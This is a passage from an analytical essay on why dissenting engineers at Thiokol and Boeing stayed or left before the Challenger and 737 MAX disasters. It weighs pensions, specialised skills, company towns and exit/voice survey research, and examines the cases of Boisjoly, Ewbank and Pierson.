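An employee who leaves before vesting gets no pension. Until 1974, American employers could set any waiting period they liked, and some required employees to stay until retirement age. Allen and his colleagues cite a 1972 sample in which only half of the workers aged 50 or over with pension coverage and at least ten years' service were fully vested. Once Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act in 1974, most firms adopted full vesting after ten years.

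If Thiokol followed this common rule, Boisjoly would have had to stay until July 1990 to keep any pension. But he had little pension to lose. After five and a half years, a plan that paid 1.5% of salary per year of service would have promised him about 8% of his salary, starting many years later. Economists have found that vesting has little effect on turnover because most people's pensions are still small when they vest. Boisjoly's pay was probably a better reason to stay. To rebut Thiokol's attempts to discredit him as an engineer, he told the MIT audience that his salary had come within $1,000 of doubling between 1980 and the summer of 1986.

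The older staff around Boisjoly may have had much more to lose. He recalled being promoted over several supervisors who had been at Thiokol for more than 20 years. Their pensions would have vested long before, and most were probably at the stage where a final-salary pension makes moving expensive. If this affected their behaviour, it could have made them quieter as well as less likely to leave.

### How Boeing froze its engineers' pension

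Boeing ended its traditional pensions in stages while it was developing the 737 MAX and bringing it into service. In March 2014 it announced that it would freeze the pensions of 68,000 nonunion employees, including managers and executives, at the start of 2016, according to the Daily Herald's *Boeing freezing nonunion workers' pensions in 2016*. They kept the benefits they had already earned. Boeing promised to pay 9% of their 2016 income into retirement savings accounts, and smaller amounts in later years (Boeing, 2014).

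SPEEA's engineers kept their pension for longer. In February 2016, 71.1% of those voting accepted a contract that would stop them earning further years of pension service after 31 December 2018 (Business Insurance, *Boeing deal with professional union freezes pension fund at end of 2018*). Under this soft freeze, later pay rises would still increase the pension for the years already earned (Kempf, 2018, *Boeing Prof and Tech retirement plan changes for 2019*). Boeing also vested every SPEEA member who was in the plan and on its active payroll on the day of the freeze.

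Suppose the freeze came when the engineer in the example was 50. She would lose the $20,500 a year from future service whether she stayed or left. But she would lose the other $11,000 only if she left, because the pension from her first 21 years would then stop growing with her salary. After the freeze, the pension would therefore still give her a reason to stay, but a weaker one.

From early 2016, engineers knew that each year until the end of 2018 would add to their pensions and that later years would add much less, which gave them a reason to stay until after the MAX's certification and first crash. If pension credit kept uneasy engineers at Boeing, more of them should have left in early 2019. That effect would be hard to detect, though, because the second crash and the grounding of the MAX that March gave people other reasons to leave. Pierson was a manager, so any traditional pension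 he had from Boeing had probably stopped growing more than two years before he retired in August 2018.

### When pensions push people out

Boeing's factory workers reacted openly when their own pension froze in October 2016. John Rothery, a toolmaker with 37 years' service, had circled his leaving date on the calendar more than a year earlier. "I was working just to build a pension," he told Johnsson in *Boeing's most experienced workers are packing up their tools*. "As of Oct. 31, there's no pension. Why stay?" In June and July 1995, more than 3,700 mechanics, engineers and technical workers took a one-time retirement offer. Boeing later rehired many of them as contractors, and the shortage of skilled staff contributed to a production breakdown in 1997.

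The clearest example among engineers came in 2022. SPEEA members could take their pensions as a lump sum, calculated by discounting future monthly payments at current interest rates. When rates rise, the lump sum falls because the retiree could in theory earn more by investing it. Kempf calculated that $3,000 a month for 35 years is worth about $906,000 at 2% interest, but only $526,000 at 6%. Boeing's plan updated its rates once a year, so anyone who retired by the end of November 2022 still got a lump sum based on the previous year's low rates.

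In August, a Boeing engineer with 35 years' service calculated that missing the pension deadline would cut his payout by more than $200,000. "I'd be working another year for free," he said in AviationPros' *Pension Deadline Could Speed Retirement of Experienced Boeing Engineers*. In November 560 engineers left, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Lost Hundreds of Experienced Seattle-Area Engineers Last Month*. About 815 had left in the previous ten months, so November's total was almost seven times the monthly average. Boeing had offered 26 key engineers about $400,000 each, mostly in shares, to stay for two years, but only nine accepted.

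The 2022 departures are good evidence that older engineers time their retirement around their pensions when a large sum depends on a known date. But most of those who left were close to retirement and would have gone within a few years anyway, so their departures are much weaker evidence that a pension would keep a 45-year-old in a job she thought was endangering passengers.

### Skills that few other employers would pay for

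An engineer who can calculate whether a beam will buckle can use that skill anywhere, but her knowledge of one booster joint, the tests run on it and whom to call at NASA is useful mainly to Thiokol. If Thiokol pays for both kinds of knowledge and an aircraft maker pays only for the general kind, she takes a pay cut by moving.

A booster-seal specialist at Thiokol in 1985 had only about four other realistic employers. Thiokol was the only company making the shuttle's boosters. United Technologies, in California, made segmented boosters with O-rings for the Titan rocket, Hercules and Aerojet made large solid-fuel motors for missiles, and NASA's Marshall centre oversaw Thiokol's work. Of the four, only Hercules had a plant in Utah, near Salt Lake City. Marshall would have been an awkward place to work for someone who objected to how the shuttle programme was handling the booster joint.

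A flight-deck specialist at Boeing in 2015 had more choice, with nine other possible employers besides airlines and regulators. Airbus was the only direct rival in large airliners, but Bombardier, Embraer, Gulfstream and Textron made smaller jets, and Honeywell, Rockwell Collins, Garmin and Thales made cockpit systems. Most of these jobs would have meant leaving Seattle, and some leaving the United States.

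These rough counts exaggerate how trapped the engineers were, because people can change specialisms. Boisjoly, for example, worked on the life-support equipment for the Apollo lunar lander and on missiles before he worked on shuttle boosters. In 1977 he took a temporary contract at Garrett AiResearch in California, where engineers with advanced degrees had spent a year and a half designing a support for a 50,000-pound heat exchanger. After about a month, he calculated that one of the support's beams would twist and fail during assembly, possibly killing someone. His supervisor and the chief engineer had a balsa-wood model built to prove him wrong, but it failed as he had predicted. About a week after he fixed the design, they offered him a permanent job.

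Boisjoly's job history could also make it harder for him to get hired. The personnel officer at Garrett called him a "transient employee" because he had already held ten jobs, and told him the company would have thrown out his résumé if he had applied in the usual way. Boisjoly thought temporary contracts were an excellent way for experienced engineers to find work, because managers could see how well they did the job. He could probably have found work elsewhere in 1985, although it might not have been permanent or in Utah.

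Engineers with specialised skills may have more power as a group than individually. In August 2026, SPEEA members rejected a contract offer from Boeing and authorised a strike. An interviewee in KIRO 7's *Boeing union ready to strike after rejecting contract offer* (2026) argued that the company needed people willing to stay and learn their "very specialized skills". Less than three weeks later, according to McIntosh's *Engineers reach new agreement with Boeing* (2026), Boeing improved the offer from an average raise of 29.4% over four years to 36.3%, by the union's estimate. KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026) reported that members ratified it on 1 October. A single cockpit specialist who threatens to leave may be bluffing, but Boeing could not quickly replace 13,000 engineers and scientists. However, the dispute was mainly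 about pay, and engineers may find it harder to unite over a safety problem that only a few of them understand.

### Brigham City and Seattle

Brigham City was close to being a company town. Its population grew from 6,790 in 1950 to 11,728 in 1960, after Thiokol built its rocket plant nearby, according to the Brigham City Museum's *Launching a New Economy*. By the time of the Challenger disaster it had about 16,000 people. Days after the disaster, the Los Angeles Times' *'We're All Sick'* reported that the plant employed 6,400 people, many of whom lived in the town. A local minister said 85% of his congregation worked for Thiokol. After a service, a woman told him that if they got their pink slip, they would be coming to see him.

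In 1986, Thiokol probably provided more than a third of the jobs in Box Elder County, where its plant stood. The Regional Economic Analysis Project puts total employment in the county at 11,072 in 1969 and 33,565 in 2022. If employment grew steadily between those dates, the county had between 16,000 and 18,000 jobs in 1986, and Thiokol had 35% to 40% of them. The estimate is rough because growth wasn't steady. The plant had about 6,000 workers in 1963, before the Defense Department phased out much of its work and Thiokol began three years of mass layoffs, according to *Analysis of Employment Service with Regard to the Thiokol Layoff* (1966).

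People in Brigham City therefore knew what it was like when the main employer shrank. This gave an engineer reason to be cautious about both quitting and speaking up. If he quit, he would almost certainly have to move to find similar work. If his warnings stopped the shuttle from flying, his neighbours might lose their jobs, since about 2,400 people at the plant worked on the NASA contract. Unlike a pension or a specialised skill, living in a company town can also make an engineer worry about what speaking up will do to other people.

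Seattle was in a similar position in 1970. Within two years Boeing had cut its workforce in the area by more than half, and local unemployment had risen above 10%. An engineer who resigned on principle then would have been looking for work alongside thousands of laid-off colleagues. By the 2010s the area had Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller technology companies. Johnsson's figures imply that Boeing had about 78,000 employees in Washington State at the start of 2016, or between 2% and 3% of the state's jobs. In 2022 Lynne Hopper, a Boeing vice president, described the market for engineers around Seattle as "very competitive".

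A software engineer could therefore leave Boeing in 2015 without moving house. Someone who wanted to keep designing airliner cockpits would probably have had to move, so for the most specialised staff the area was still partly a company town. Even so, the contrast may help explain why the people known to have left early all came from Boeing.

### How well the explanations fit individual engineers

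Boisjoly had changed jobs too often to count as an engineer trapped at one company for life. Thiokol was his fourteenth job in 20 years, while Allen and his colleagues cite an estimate that a typical American holds ten in a lifetime. He resigned from Autonetics in 1963 because he feared that asking for a transfer had made him vulnerable to layoffs. His supervisor was shocked and tried hard to keep him. Boisjoly had been happy there, and he came to think it was a mistake to leave without talking to the supervisor first.

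Boisjoly had moved often, but by 1985 he was in his late forties and had chosen northern Utah as the place to finish his career. James Melcher, a professor who questioned him at MIT, said that Boisjoly had been mayor of a small community there and that it shunned him after the disaster. His attachment to the area was probably a stronger reason to stay than his pension or specialised skills. But that attachment was his choice, and he knew better than most engineers how to find another job.

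The material explanations fit Ebeling better. He was about 59 at the time of the Challenger disaster, an age when each extra year can add a lot to a final-salary pension, and his daughter worked at the same plant. But he could also expect to retire soon, and nothing he said afterwards suggests that money kept him there. Ewbank was young and had only a few years' service when he left Boeing in 2015, so he had little pension to lose and plenty of time to build another career. His departure also fits the material explanations, although most young Boeing engineers with short service did not leave over safety.

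Boisjoly thought material interests had more influence on managers. He believed Mason would have given up and gone home if any of the three executives he consulted the night before the launch had refused to support it. Boisjoly and his colleagues concluded that once people reach that level, they "have to protect it". He had given up his own managerial post, but he thought most people would try to keep theirs at all costs.

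Resigning quietly in 1985 might have done Boisjoly less harm than speaking publicly did in 1986. Four years after the disaster, Pennisi, in *Challenger's Whistle-Blower*, described him as an outcast who was starting several new careers. An engineer who leaves quietly can usually count on a reference and friendly former colleagues, but one who testifies against the company may be unable to find work elsewhere in the industry.

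Pensions, skills and the local job market also can't explain why the engineers kept working on the booster. About 4,000 people at the Thiokol plant did not work directly on the NASA contract, and the company also made motors for the Trident and MX missiles. Managers outside the shuttle programme already came to Boisjoly for help with fasteners, materials and failure analysis. If he had only wanted to get away from the joint, he could have asked to join one of their teams and kept his house, salary and years of service.

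## What surveys show about who leaves and who speaks up

If Boisjoly had moved to the Trident or MX team, he would have left the booster joint without leaving Thiokol. Psychologists who study unhappy employees usually count such a transfer as exit, along with quitting, looking for another job and even thinking about quitting. Their surveys cover hundreds of people at a time, so they can separate motives that are hard to tell apart in one engineer's case. For example, if people stay because of what they would lose by leaving, employees with more to lose should be less inclined to leave than equally unhappy colleagues.

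### Staying and doing less

Hirschman's three terms leave out the employee who stays, says nothing and stops trying. Caryl Rusbult called this response neglect and first described it in research on romantic relationships. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) applied it to jobs, where it means letting things get worse by putting in less effort, arriving late, missing work or making more mistakes.

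The four-way scheme classes exit and voice as active responses, and loyalty and neglect as passive ones. It also classes voice and loyalty as constructive and exit and neglect as destructive, but only by how they affect the relationship between employee and employer. A resignation that saved a shuttle crew would still count as destructive. "Loyalty" has a narrower meaning here than in Hirschman's book. It means waiting quietly and hopefully for things to improve, so "patience" is a better name for it. Voice is broad enough to include talking to a supervisor, going to a union and whistle-blowing, so Boisjoly's memos and his testimony to the Presidential Commission would both count.

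Neglect is a particular danger in aerospace because an employee can stay in the job but stop making careful checks. It is also hard to recognise from outside. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that some workers at Boeing's 737 factory called in sick just to get a day's rest. Absence counts as neglect in the scheme, but these workers were tired and may have cared a great deal about the aircraft.

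### Leaving is easier to predict than speaking up

Rusbult and her colleagues expected an employee's response to depend on overall job satisfaction, investment in the job, and the quality of the alternatives. Investment meant whatever the employee had put into the job and would lose by leaving, such as years of service, training that is useless elsewhere, an unvested pension and friends at work. Alternatives included other jobs and early retirement.

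Of the 864 union members at a large communications company who were sent questionnaires in spring 1983, 473 replied. The table shows how strongly each factor was related to each response, with the other two factors held constant. A figure of 0.23 means that people one standard deviation above average on that factor, or higher than about 84% of their colleagues, typically scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on that response.

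| Response | Satisfaction | Investment | Alternatives | Variation explained by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | −0.43 | −0.12 | +0.23 | 34% |
| Voice | No clear link | +0.16 | +0.28 | 8% |
| Patience | +0.33 | No clear link | No clear link | 12% |
| Neglect | −0.11 | −0.12 | No clear link | 2.5% |

These results partly support the material explanations. People with more invested and worse alternatives were less inclined to leave, but satisfaction mattered more than both factors combined. The results imply that a booster-seal specialist who is one standard deviation above average on investment and one below on alternatives would be about a third of a standard deviation below average in her inclination to leave. If she were also one standard deviation less satisfied than average, she would be slightly above average. Her investment and poor alternatives would roughly cancel out the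 effect of her unhappiness, which is a substantial effect but not enough to keep everyone from leaving.

The same specialist would be slightly less inclined than average to speak up, because her poor alternatives would outweigh her large investment. Boisjoly spoke up more than this would predict. He had changed jobs frequently, so he may have had better alternatives than most of his colleagues. More importantly, the three factors explain very little about voice, partly because voice is hard to measure. Employees' answers to the different questions about it were not very consistent, because someone who will talk to a supervisor won't necessarily go to the union. A single score for voice therefore hides the difference between raising a concern and escalating it.

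Hirschman and Schoppa disagree about whether being able to leave makes voice stronger. Employees who could leave more easily because they had good alternatives said they spoke up more, as Hirschman's original advice would suggest. However, the questionnaire measured how readily people spoke, not whether anyone listened, and Schoppa's argument is mainly about what makes protest succeed.

Employees who were more inclined to leave were also somewhat more inclined to speak up, with a correlation of 0.21. This supports Barry's objection that exit and voice are separate decisions. Explaining why the engineers did not quit may therefore do little to explain why they objected, since a large pension could keep both outspoken and silent engineers from quitting.

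NASA's engineers were federal employees, and in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, Rusbult and Lowery tested the same ideas on a 1979 survey of federal staff. Greater satisfaction and investment were again associated with more voice and patience and less exit and neglect. The link between satisfaction and voice had not appeared among the communications workers. These results fit an engineer like Rocha, who presumably had a great deal invested in NASA, though the survey covered federal employees in general.

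None of this shows that investment or alternatives caused the responses. An employee who has already decided to leave will look for other jobs and learn that some exist, which would produce the same link between alternatives and exit.

### Experiments on quitting and objecting

Experiments can deal with this problem because the researchers decide who has good alternatives. In one, Rusbult and her colleagues asked 128 psychology students to imagine working for a supervisor who had begun giving arbitrary and inconsistent instructions. Some students read that they had an attractive job offer, and others that they had a poor one. The students rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to respond in various ways. Exit averaged 5.65 with a good offer and 2.44 with a poor one. Voice differed much less, averaging 6.75 and 6.21.

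The students, then, expected to speak up in almost any circumstances, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people what they would do. On the morning before the teleconference, most of Thiokol's engineers would probably have rated themselves as very likely to speak up, but none of them answered when Reinartz asked for other views that night.

Another experiment came closer to real behaviour. Eighty students worked in a simulated newsroom, decoding reports written in an invented shorthand, for a supervisor they believed was watching through a one-way mirror. Over three sessions the work got harder and the supervisor's comments got ruder, ending with "Are you awake!" The researchers randomly varied the expected pay for the present task and for an alternative one. They also gave half the students training specific to the decoding task and the other half general training about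 newsrooms. At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor, which let them ask to transfer, propose changes, say they were content or admit they had lost enthusiasm.

| Students' situation (40 in each group) | Exit | Voice | Patience | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid alternative | 16 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Poorly paid alternative | 8 | 12 | 7 | 13 |
| Task-specific training | 11 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
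| General training | 13 | 10 | 4 | 13 |

Twice as many students asked to transfer when the alternative paid well, but about the same number proposed changes. Task-specific training, which resembles an engineer's knowledge of one booster joint, barely affected how many asked to transfer. Students with the training were more likely to choose one of the two constructive memos (22 to 14), mostly because fewer of them chose neglect. The training therefore seems to have had more effect on whether students kept trying than on whether they stayed.

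These differences are close to what chance could produce with so few students. Each student could also send only one memo, so anyone who wanted to complain first and transfer later had to choose. Nobody's life depended on the shorthand, and a student who decided badly faced only a dull hour. Still, researchers have rarely controlled the alternatives and recorded whether people objected or left. The students had the same choice Boisjoly had inside Thiokol, between trying to fix a job and transferring out of it.

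The students also rated their intentions after each session. As conditions got worse, their inclinations towards exit, voice and neglect rose, and patience fell. Hirschman's curve predicts that voice rises with discontent, but it does not account for the rise in neglect. A manager who waits for an engineer to object more strongly may instead see the engineer's work get worse.

### The kind of person who speaks up

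Personality may explain voice better than circumstances do. *Personality and Work Situational Predictors of Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Roberts, 2004) summarises Michael Withey and William Cooper's 1989 findings on locus of control, the extent to which people believe that what happens to them depends on their own actions. Among the graduate students and accountants they studied, those who believed this strongly were more likely to use voice when dissatisfied, and less likely to choose exit, loyalty or neglect.

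Roberts then surveyed 156 professionals, including managers, lawyers, teachers and nurses. She measured traits such as self-control and extraversion, and job features such as support from bosses. Job features predicted exit and patience better than personality did, while personality was better at predicting voice and neglect. Her sample was small, and people who see themselves as assertive may describe their conduct at work the same way. But her result agrees with the survey of communications workers, in which satisfaction, investment and alternatives predicted exit much better than they predicted voice.

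The five usual explanations of why dissenting engineers stayed omit temperament, but Boisjoly's career suggests that it belongs among them. Before joining Thiokol, he had won his arguments over the missile bolt and the support beam. Those wins may have taught him that objecting works, or he may have been inclined to object anyway. Either would lead him to expect some influence, which, according to Hirschman, is a reason to stay and argue.

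Roberts also divided voice into two kinds, following Mariët Hagedoorn and colleagues (1999). Considerate voice looks for a solution that suits both the employee and the organisation, while aggressive voice tries to win the argument, for instance by describing the problem as negatively as possible. In Hagedoorn's study, more satisfied employees used slightly more considerate voice (a correlation of 0.17) and less aggressive voice (−0.30). These opposite tendencies could partly cancel out in a single score, which may be why the communications workers' satisfaction had no clear link with voice.

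The distinction works less well for a lethal hazard. An engineer who believes a seal may fail has good reason to describe the problem as negatively as the evidence allows and to try to prove she is right. A questionnaire designed for disputes with a supervisor could classify this as aggressive, even though she would be acting in the interest of the crew and arguably of the company.

### Unions and the decision to quit

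Boeing's engineers had a union, SPEEA, and union members in general quit less often than other workers with similar wages. The economist Richard Freeman uses Hirschman's theory to explain why. A union gives unhappy workers an alternative to quitting, because they can file a grievance and have an outside arbitrator settle it.

As with pensions, selection may explain the difference, because unions may organise workplaces where people were already inclined to stay. Freeman used a statistical method that allows for lasting differences between workers, and found that most of the gap in quit rates came from unions changing how people behaved. *The Effect of Unionism on Worker Attachment to Firms* (1979) also found, using several sets of data on individual workers, that unions substantially lengthened the time people stayed with an employer. Higher wages, fewer dismissals and the selection of stable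 workers did not account for most of the effect. This is better evidence of an influence on quitting than economists have found for pensions.

Boeing's engineers may therefore have stayed partly because they had somewhere to take their complaints. But grievance procedures mostly deal with pay, discipline and working conditions. An arbitrator might overturn an unfair dismissal, but would not normally decide whether MCAS should rely on one sensor or two. A union could keep a worried engineer at Boeing by settling her other complaints, without giving her any more influence over the aircraft. She might speak more freely if she knew the union would defend her, but the union members who told KUOW they could not share their concerns evidently did not feel protected enough.

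The communications workers surveyed in 1983 were all union members too, so their answers are probably a better guide to Boeing's engineers than to managers such as McDonald and Ebeling.

### When speaking up is followed by departures

Researchers have often assumed that people who can air their concerns are less likely to quit. *Voice More and Stay Longer*, a study of ethical supervisors, cites several earlier works for this view, including Hirschman's book. But employees who speak up also find out whether anyone will act on their concerns, and they may leave if no one does.

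McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, studied the relationship between speaking up (voice) and leaving (exit) in 136 restaurants, using information from several sources at two points in time. They found that the relationship depended on three characteristics of managers, all of which signalled whether they were able and willing to make changes. This makes sense if employees complain partly to find out whether anything will change. A waiter who reports a broken oven to a manager with no budget learns that it won't be fixed, and may leave sooner than if he had kept hoping.

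The study compared restaurants, not individual workers, so the people who left a restaurant where staff often spoke up were not necessarily the ones who had spoken. Restaurant workers can usually find similar work nearby, which a specialist in booster joints could not. When leaving is harder, the same disappointment might lead people to stay silent or neglect their work instead of resigning. The restaurant pattern fits Boisjoly's departure from Thiokol, after the company had kept him out of the redesign, better than it fits his conduct before the disaster.

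People can also give up on an organisation well before they leave it. According to a summary of *Quitting Before Leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008), employees who had psychologically detached from their employer spoke up less, while those who still felt attached spoke up more. Silence is therefore not always a sign of fear. At Boeing, Rabin and Dickson described colleagues who were careful or scared, but some of the silent ones may have stopped expecting anything to change. A promise not to punish critics might encourage a frightened engineer to speak up but would do little to persuade one who had given up.

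It also suggests that pensions and other rewards for long service can keep a detached engineer in her job for years after she has stopped objecting, so a company with very few resignations may still have lost much of its internal criticism.

### Pressure on Boeing's certification staff

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers, so Boeing paid these authorised representatives even though they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. A whistleblower later gave the survey results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

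More than 520 people answered the survey, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once (about 31% of all respondents). In their comments, they blamed heavy workloads and tight schedules. Some also cited confusion between their work for the FAA and their role as Boeing's technical experts.

When members of Congress asked about the survey in 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. John Hamilton, the chief engineer, added that Boeing trained managers in how to treat authorised representatives and that the FAA had audited the company's response. The 97% is a good result, but employees can know the procedure and still think that using it would be useless or bad for their careers. Rocha, for example, knew how to reach the head of engineering at his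 centre but did not send the e-mail.

Nobody knows how many other employees shared the worries raised in the famous cases, but the survey gives some indication. About 200 of Boeing's certification staff reported undue pressure, while only a handful of people are publicly known to have left the company over safety before the crashes. The 200 can't all be counted as dissenters who chose to stay, because someone can feel pressured to finish paperwork by a deadline without believing that an aircraft is dangerous. Some may also have resisted the pressure successfully, or left soon afterwards without publicity.

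People who had already left, such as Ewbank, who had been gone for more than a year by November 2016, could not take part in the survey. Their absence could make the problem look smaller, because some of the people who minded most had gone. If 450 of 1,000 staff feel undue pressure, and 100 of those 450 quit before the survey and are not replaced, the survey will find 350 of 900, or 39%, instead of 45%. The survey could also overstate the problem if employees with a complaint were more willing than others to fill in the questionnaire.

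## What happened when aerospace insiders did leave

In the 737 MAX case, Ewbank's departure from Boeing comes closest to showing what happens when a dissenting engineer quits. He left in April 2015, and eleven months later Boeing changed MCAS so that one faulty sensor could set it off. It is unclear whether Boeing would have made the same change if he had stayed.

### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected cross-check

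Boeing hired Ewbank in 2010 to work on cockpit systems. He studied crashes in which pilots had lost control and helped design features that might prevent them. Gates and colleagues describe a memo from around 2014 in which he and several veteran colleagues proposed six improvements. One was synthetic airspeed, the cross-check on airspeed data that managers later rejected three times. The vice president in charge of Boeing's engineering design centres had signed the memo. But Boeing had promised airlines that their 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. Ludtke says his manager told him Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

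Ewbank explained several years later why he had left. In a 2019 complaint, quoted in CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety*, he wrote that he had stood up for safety and quality "but was unable to actually have an effect". In terms of the earlier inequality, he thought *a*, his influence inside the company, was about zero. In a June 2020 letter to a Senate committee, reported by Gates in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*, he said he had left "in protest" and that his manager had told him before he left, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

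Both statements date from after the crashes. Neither CNN nor Gates mentions any public protest in 2015, so outsiders had no way to tell his departure from an ordinary career break.

The best argument that he should have stayed is that he was trained to notice the kind of flaw Boeing introduced in 2016. When he left, MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it had less power to push the nose down. In March 2016 Boeing made it depend on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Ludtke told Gates and colleagues that his department "never designed anything without comparators", meaning monitors that compare independent sensors and switch a system off if they disagree. An engineer used to that practice might well have asked why MCAS had no comparator. He also wouldn't have had to win the argument about synthetic airspeed, because software that compared the aircraft's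 two existing angle-of-attack sensors would have been simpler.

But people with the same habits were still at Boeing, including Ludtke, who stayed until 2017. Either he didn't hear about the change to MCAS or he couldn't stop it, and Ewbank, a younger engineer with five years at the company, would probably have done no better. In December 2015 another Boeing engineer wrote the e-mail asking whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and the company went ahead anyway. At most, Ewbank might have pressed the point harder, given how long his group had pushed for synthetic airspeed.

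It is also uncertain how much the rejected system would have helped. Ludtke saw "a very good chance" that it would have prevented the crashes, and Carlo Ruelos, who first championed it at Boeing, agreed. Craig, the former chief pilot, declined to say whether it would have, and doubted the system was ready for the MAX. Ewbank himself wrote that nobody could say for certain that any version of it would have prevented the accidents. Managers had already turned it down before he left, so staying would have mattered only if they had later changed their minds.

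Ewbank returned to Boeing in November 2018 to work on the 777X airliner. He told the Senate that he then saw the accidents he had tried to prevent happen, although the first, the crash of Lion Air flight 610, was on 29 October, before his return. Seven weeks after the second crash, he filed a complaint through Boeing's internal ethics system. Among other things, he alleged that European regulators had once asked Boeing about incidents involving a confusing autothrottle alert, that he had found five more, and that his manager had decided not to report them. If this happened before April 2015, he could have told the regulators himself when he left Boeing.

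Ewbank's complaint had more visible effects than his departure. Boeing gave it to the Justice Department, and the FBI interviewed him. By June 2020, according to Gates, the improvements under discussion for the MAX reportedly included synthetic airspeed or an equivalent. Boeing put Ewbank on leave after the *Seattle Times* published his complaint, but said he remained an employee in good standing. Voice appears to have worked better than exit in his case, though he had also used voice before 2015 without success. The two crashes and the criminal investigation that had taken place by 2019 probably explain most of the difference.

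### Ed Pierson, before and after he retired

Pierson raised much the same concern with Boeing as an employee and then as an outsider, within nine months. He had commanded a US Navy squadron before joining the company in 2008, and by 2018 he was a senior manager at its 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle. He told Congress in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019) that Boeing raised production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month in June 2018, although the factory was already far behind schedule. The backlog of late jobs was more than ten times its normal level, planned overtime had more than doubled, and quality problems had risen by over 30%.

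| Date | What Pierson did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2018 | E-mailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, recommending a production halt | Campbell wrote that safety and quality came before schedule, but did not address the halt |
| 18 July 2018 | Met Campbell, repeated the recommendation and asked for a check on quality risks | Campbell refused to stop the line but promised the check |
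| 1 August 2018 | Retired, having shared the e-mails with colleagues who he hoped would follow the matter up | No action that he knows of |
| Late 2018, after the first crash | Telephoned Boeing's communications office to reach staff helping the investigators | Weeks of calls led nowhere |
| 19 December 2018 | Wrote to Muilenburg, the chief executive | Boeing's general counsel, Michael Luttig, telephoned on 7 January |
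| 21 and 22 January 2019 | Proposed that a team examine factory data and interview workers | Luttig said Boeing had seen no issues in the rest of the 737 fleet |
| Early February 2019 | E-mailed a detailed list of concerns | On 14 February a company lawyer wrote that Boeing's data suggested no hidden quality or safety problems |
| 19 February 2019 | Wrote to the board of directors | No reply before the second crash, on 10 March |

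Pierson could still reach Boeing's leaders after he left. As an employee he had reached the head of the 737 programme, and after retiring he reached the chief executive's office, though the Lion Air crash had probably made the company more willing to take his calls. But he could no longer see what was happening in the factory. In February 2019 he wrote of the risk the company "was (is still?) taking". If he had still worked there, he could have walked across the factory floor to find out whether it still was.

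He failed to halt production from either position. When he told Campbell that he had seen the military stop operations over less, Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization."

Pierson calls his retirement voluntary. He doesn't say that he left in protest or threatened to leave, so his case is a weak test of whether resigning puts pressure on a company. His account has also grown stronger with time. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, Pierson (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that before the second crash he had warned Boeing's lawyers, chief executive and board to shut down the factory. His 2019 statement mentions a shutdown only in his dealings with Campbell. In it, he describes his winter letters and calls as requests for contact with the investigation team, an assessment of the factory and, in the letter to the board, urgent action.

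Boeing replied, as CFO reported in 2019, that no authority investigating the accidents had found that conditions in the factory "contributed in any way". That was a fair answer at the time. Mechanics had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor the day before the crash, and Indonesian investigators concluded that the replacement, a used part, had probably arrived miscalibrated from a Florida repair shop. Pierson responded that the original sensor had also proved faulty, on an aircraft only a few months old.

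The cause of the false reading in the second crash is more disputed. In December 2022 Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical defects dating from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. In either case, MCAS turned a bad reading into a crash, and the halt at Renton that Pierson argued for in July 2018 would not have fixed that flaw in the software.

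He did no better with the regulators at first. He told Boeing's board on 12 March 2019 that he would contact them, but an NTSB investigator did not interview him until 26 June, and in August the agency wrote that his concerns were outside the scope of its work on the crashes. He kept campaigning and now runs the Foundation for Aviation Safety, which gave the head of the FAA a list of 35 problems in March 2024. By then a panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and investigators had found that the plane left Renton without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. That accident supports what he had been saying about the factory much better than the two crashes do. Someone campaigning from outside may have to wait years for an event that gets people to listen.

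### NASA's safety advisers

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, and it has advised NASA since. In the early 2000s, its members worked for it two to five days a month and had careers elsewhere. They would lose very little by leaving, unlike engineers at Thiokol and Boeing.

Two days after the loss of Columbia, *NASA Dismissed Advisers Who Warned About Safety* (Broad and Hulse, 2003) reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants when the panel warned of safety troubles ahead. Government Executive's *NASA denies allegations surrounding dismissal of safety advisers* (2003) repeated the story, also placing the warning before the removals.

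NASA asked the seven to step down before the warning appeared in March 2002, so the warning can't have been the reason for their removal. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002), NASA adopted a new charter in April 2001 and asked them to step down shortly afterwards. NASA (2001) announced their replacements on 9 August 2001.

That doesn't entirely clear NASA. The panel's previous report had criticised NASA's short-term planning for the shuttle, and Seymour Himmel, one of the members removed, told Broad and Hulse that "we were telling it like it was". NASA replied that the departing advisers had served for an average of 12 years and that it wanted newer skills. It had also set a six-year limit. Twelve years is a long time for an outside adviser, so NASA may have had a good reason to replace them, but it could also have been glad to see its critics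 go.

Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral, was so upset by the removals that he resigned. This was as clear a protest as any in these cases, but the panel's annual report says only that one other member "left the Panel at about the same time". A member of Congress reading it would not have learned that anyone had objected. NASA had kept four members, and Kauderer was the only one of them to leave. Having little to lose by resigning was evidently not enough to make the other three leave, though they may have thought the rotation reasonable.

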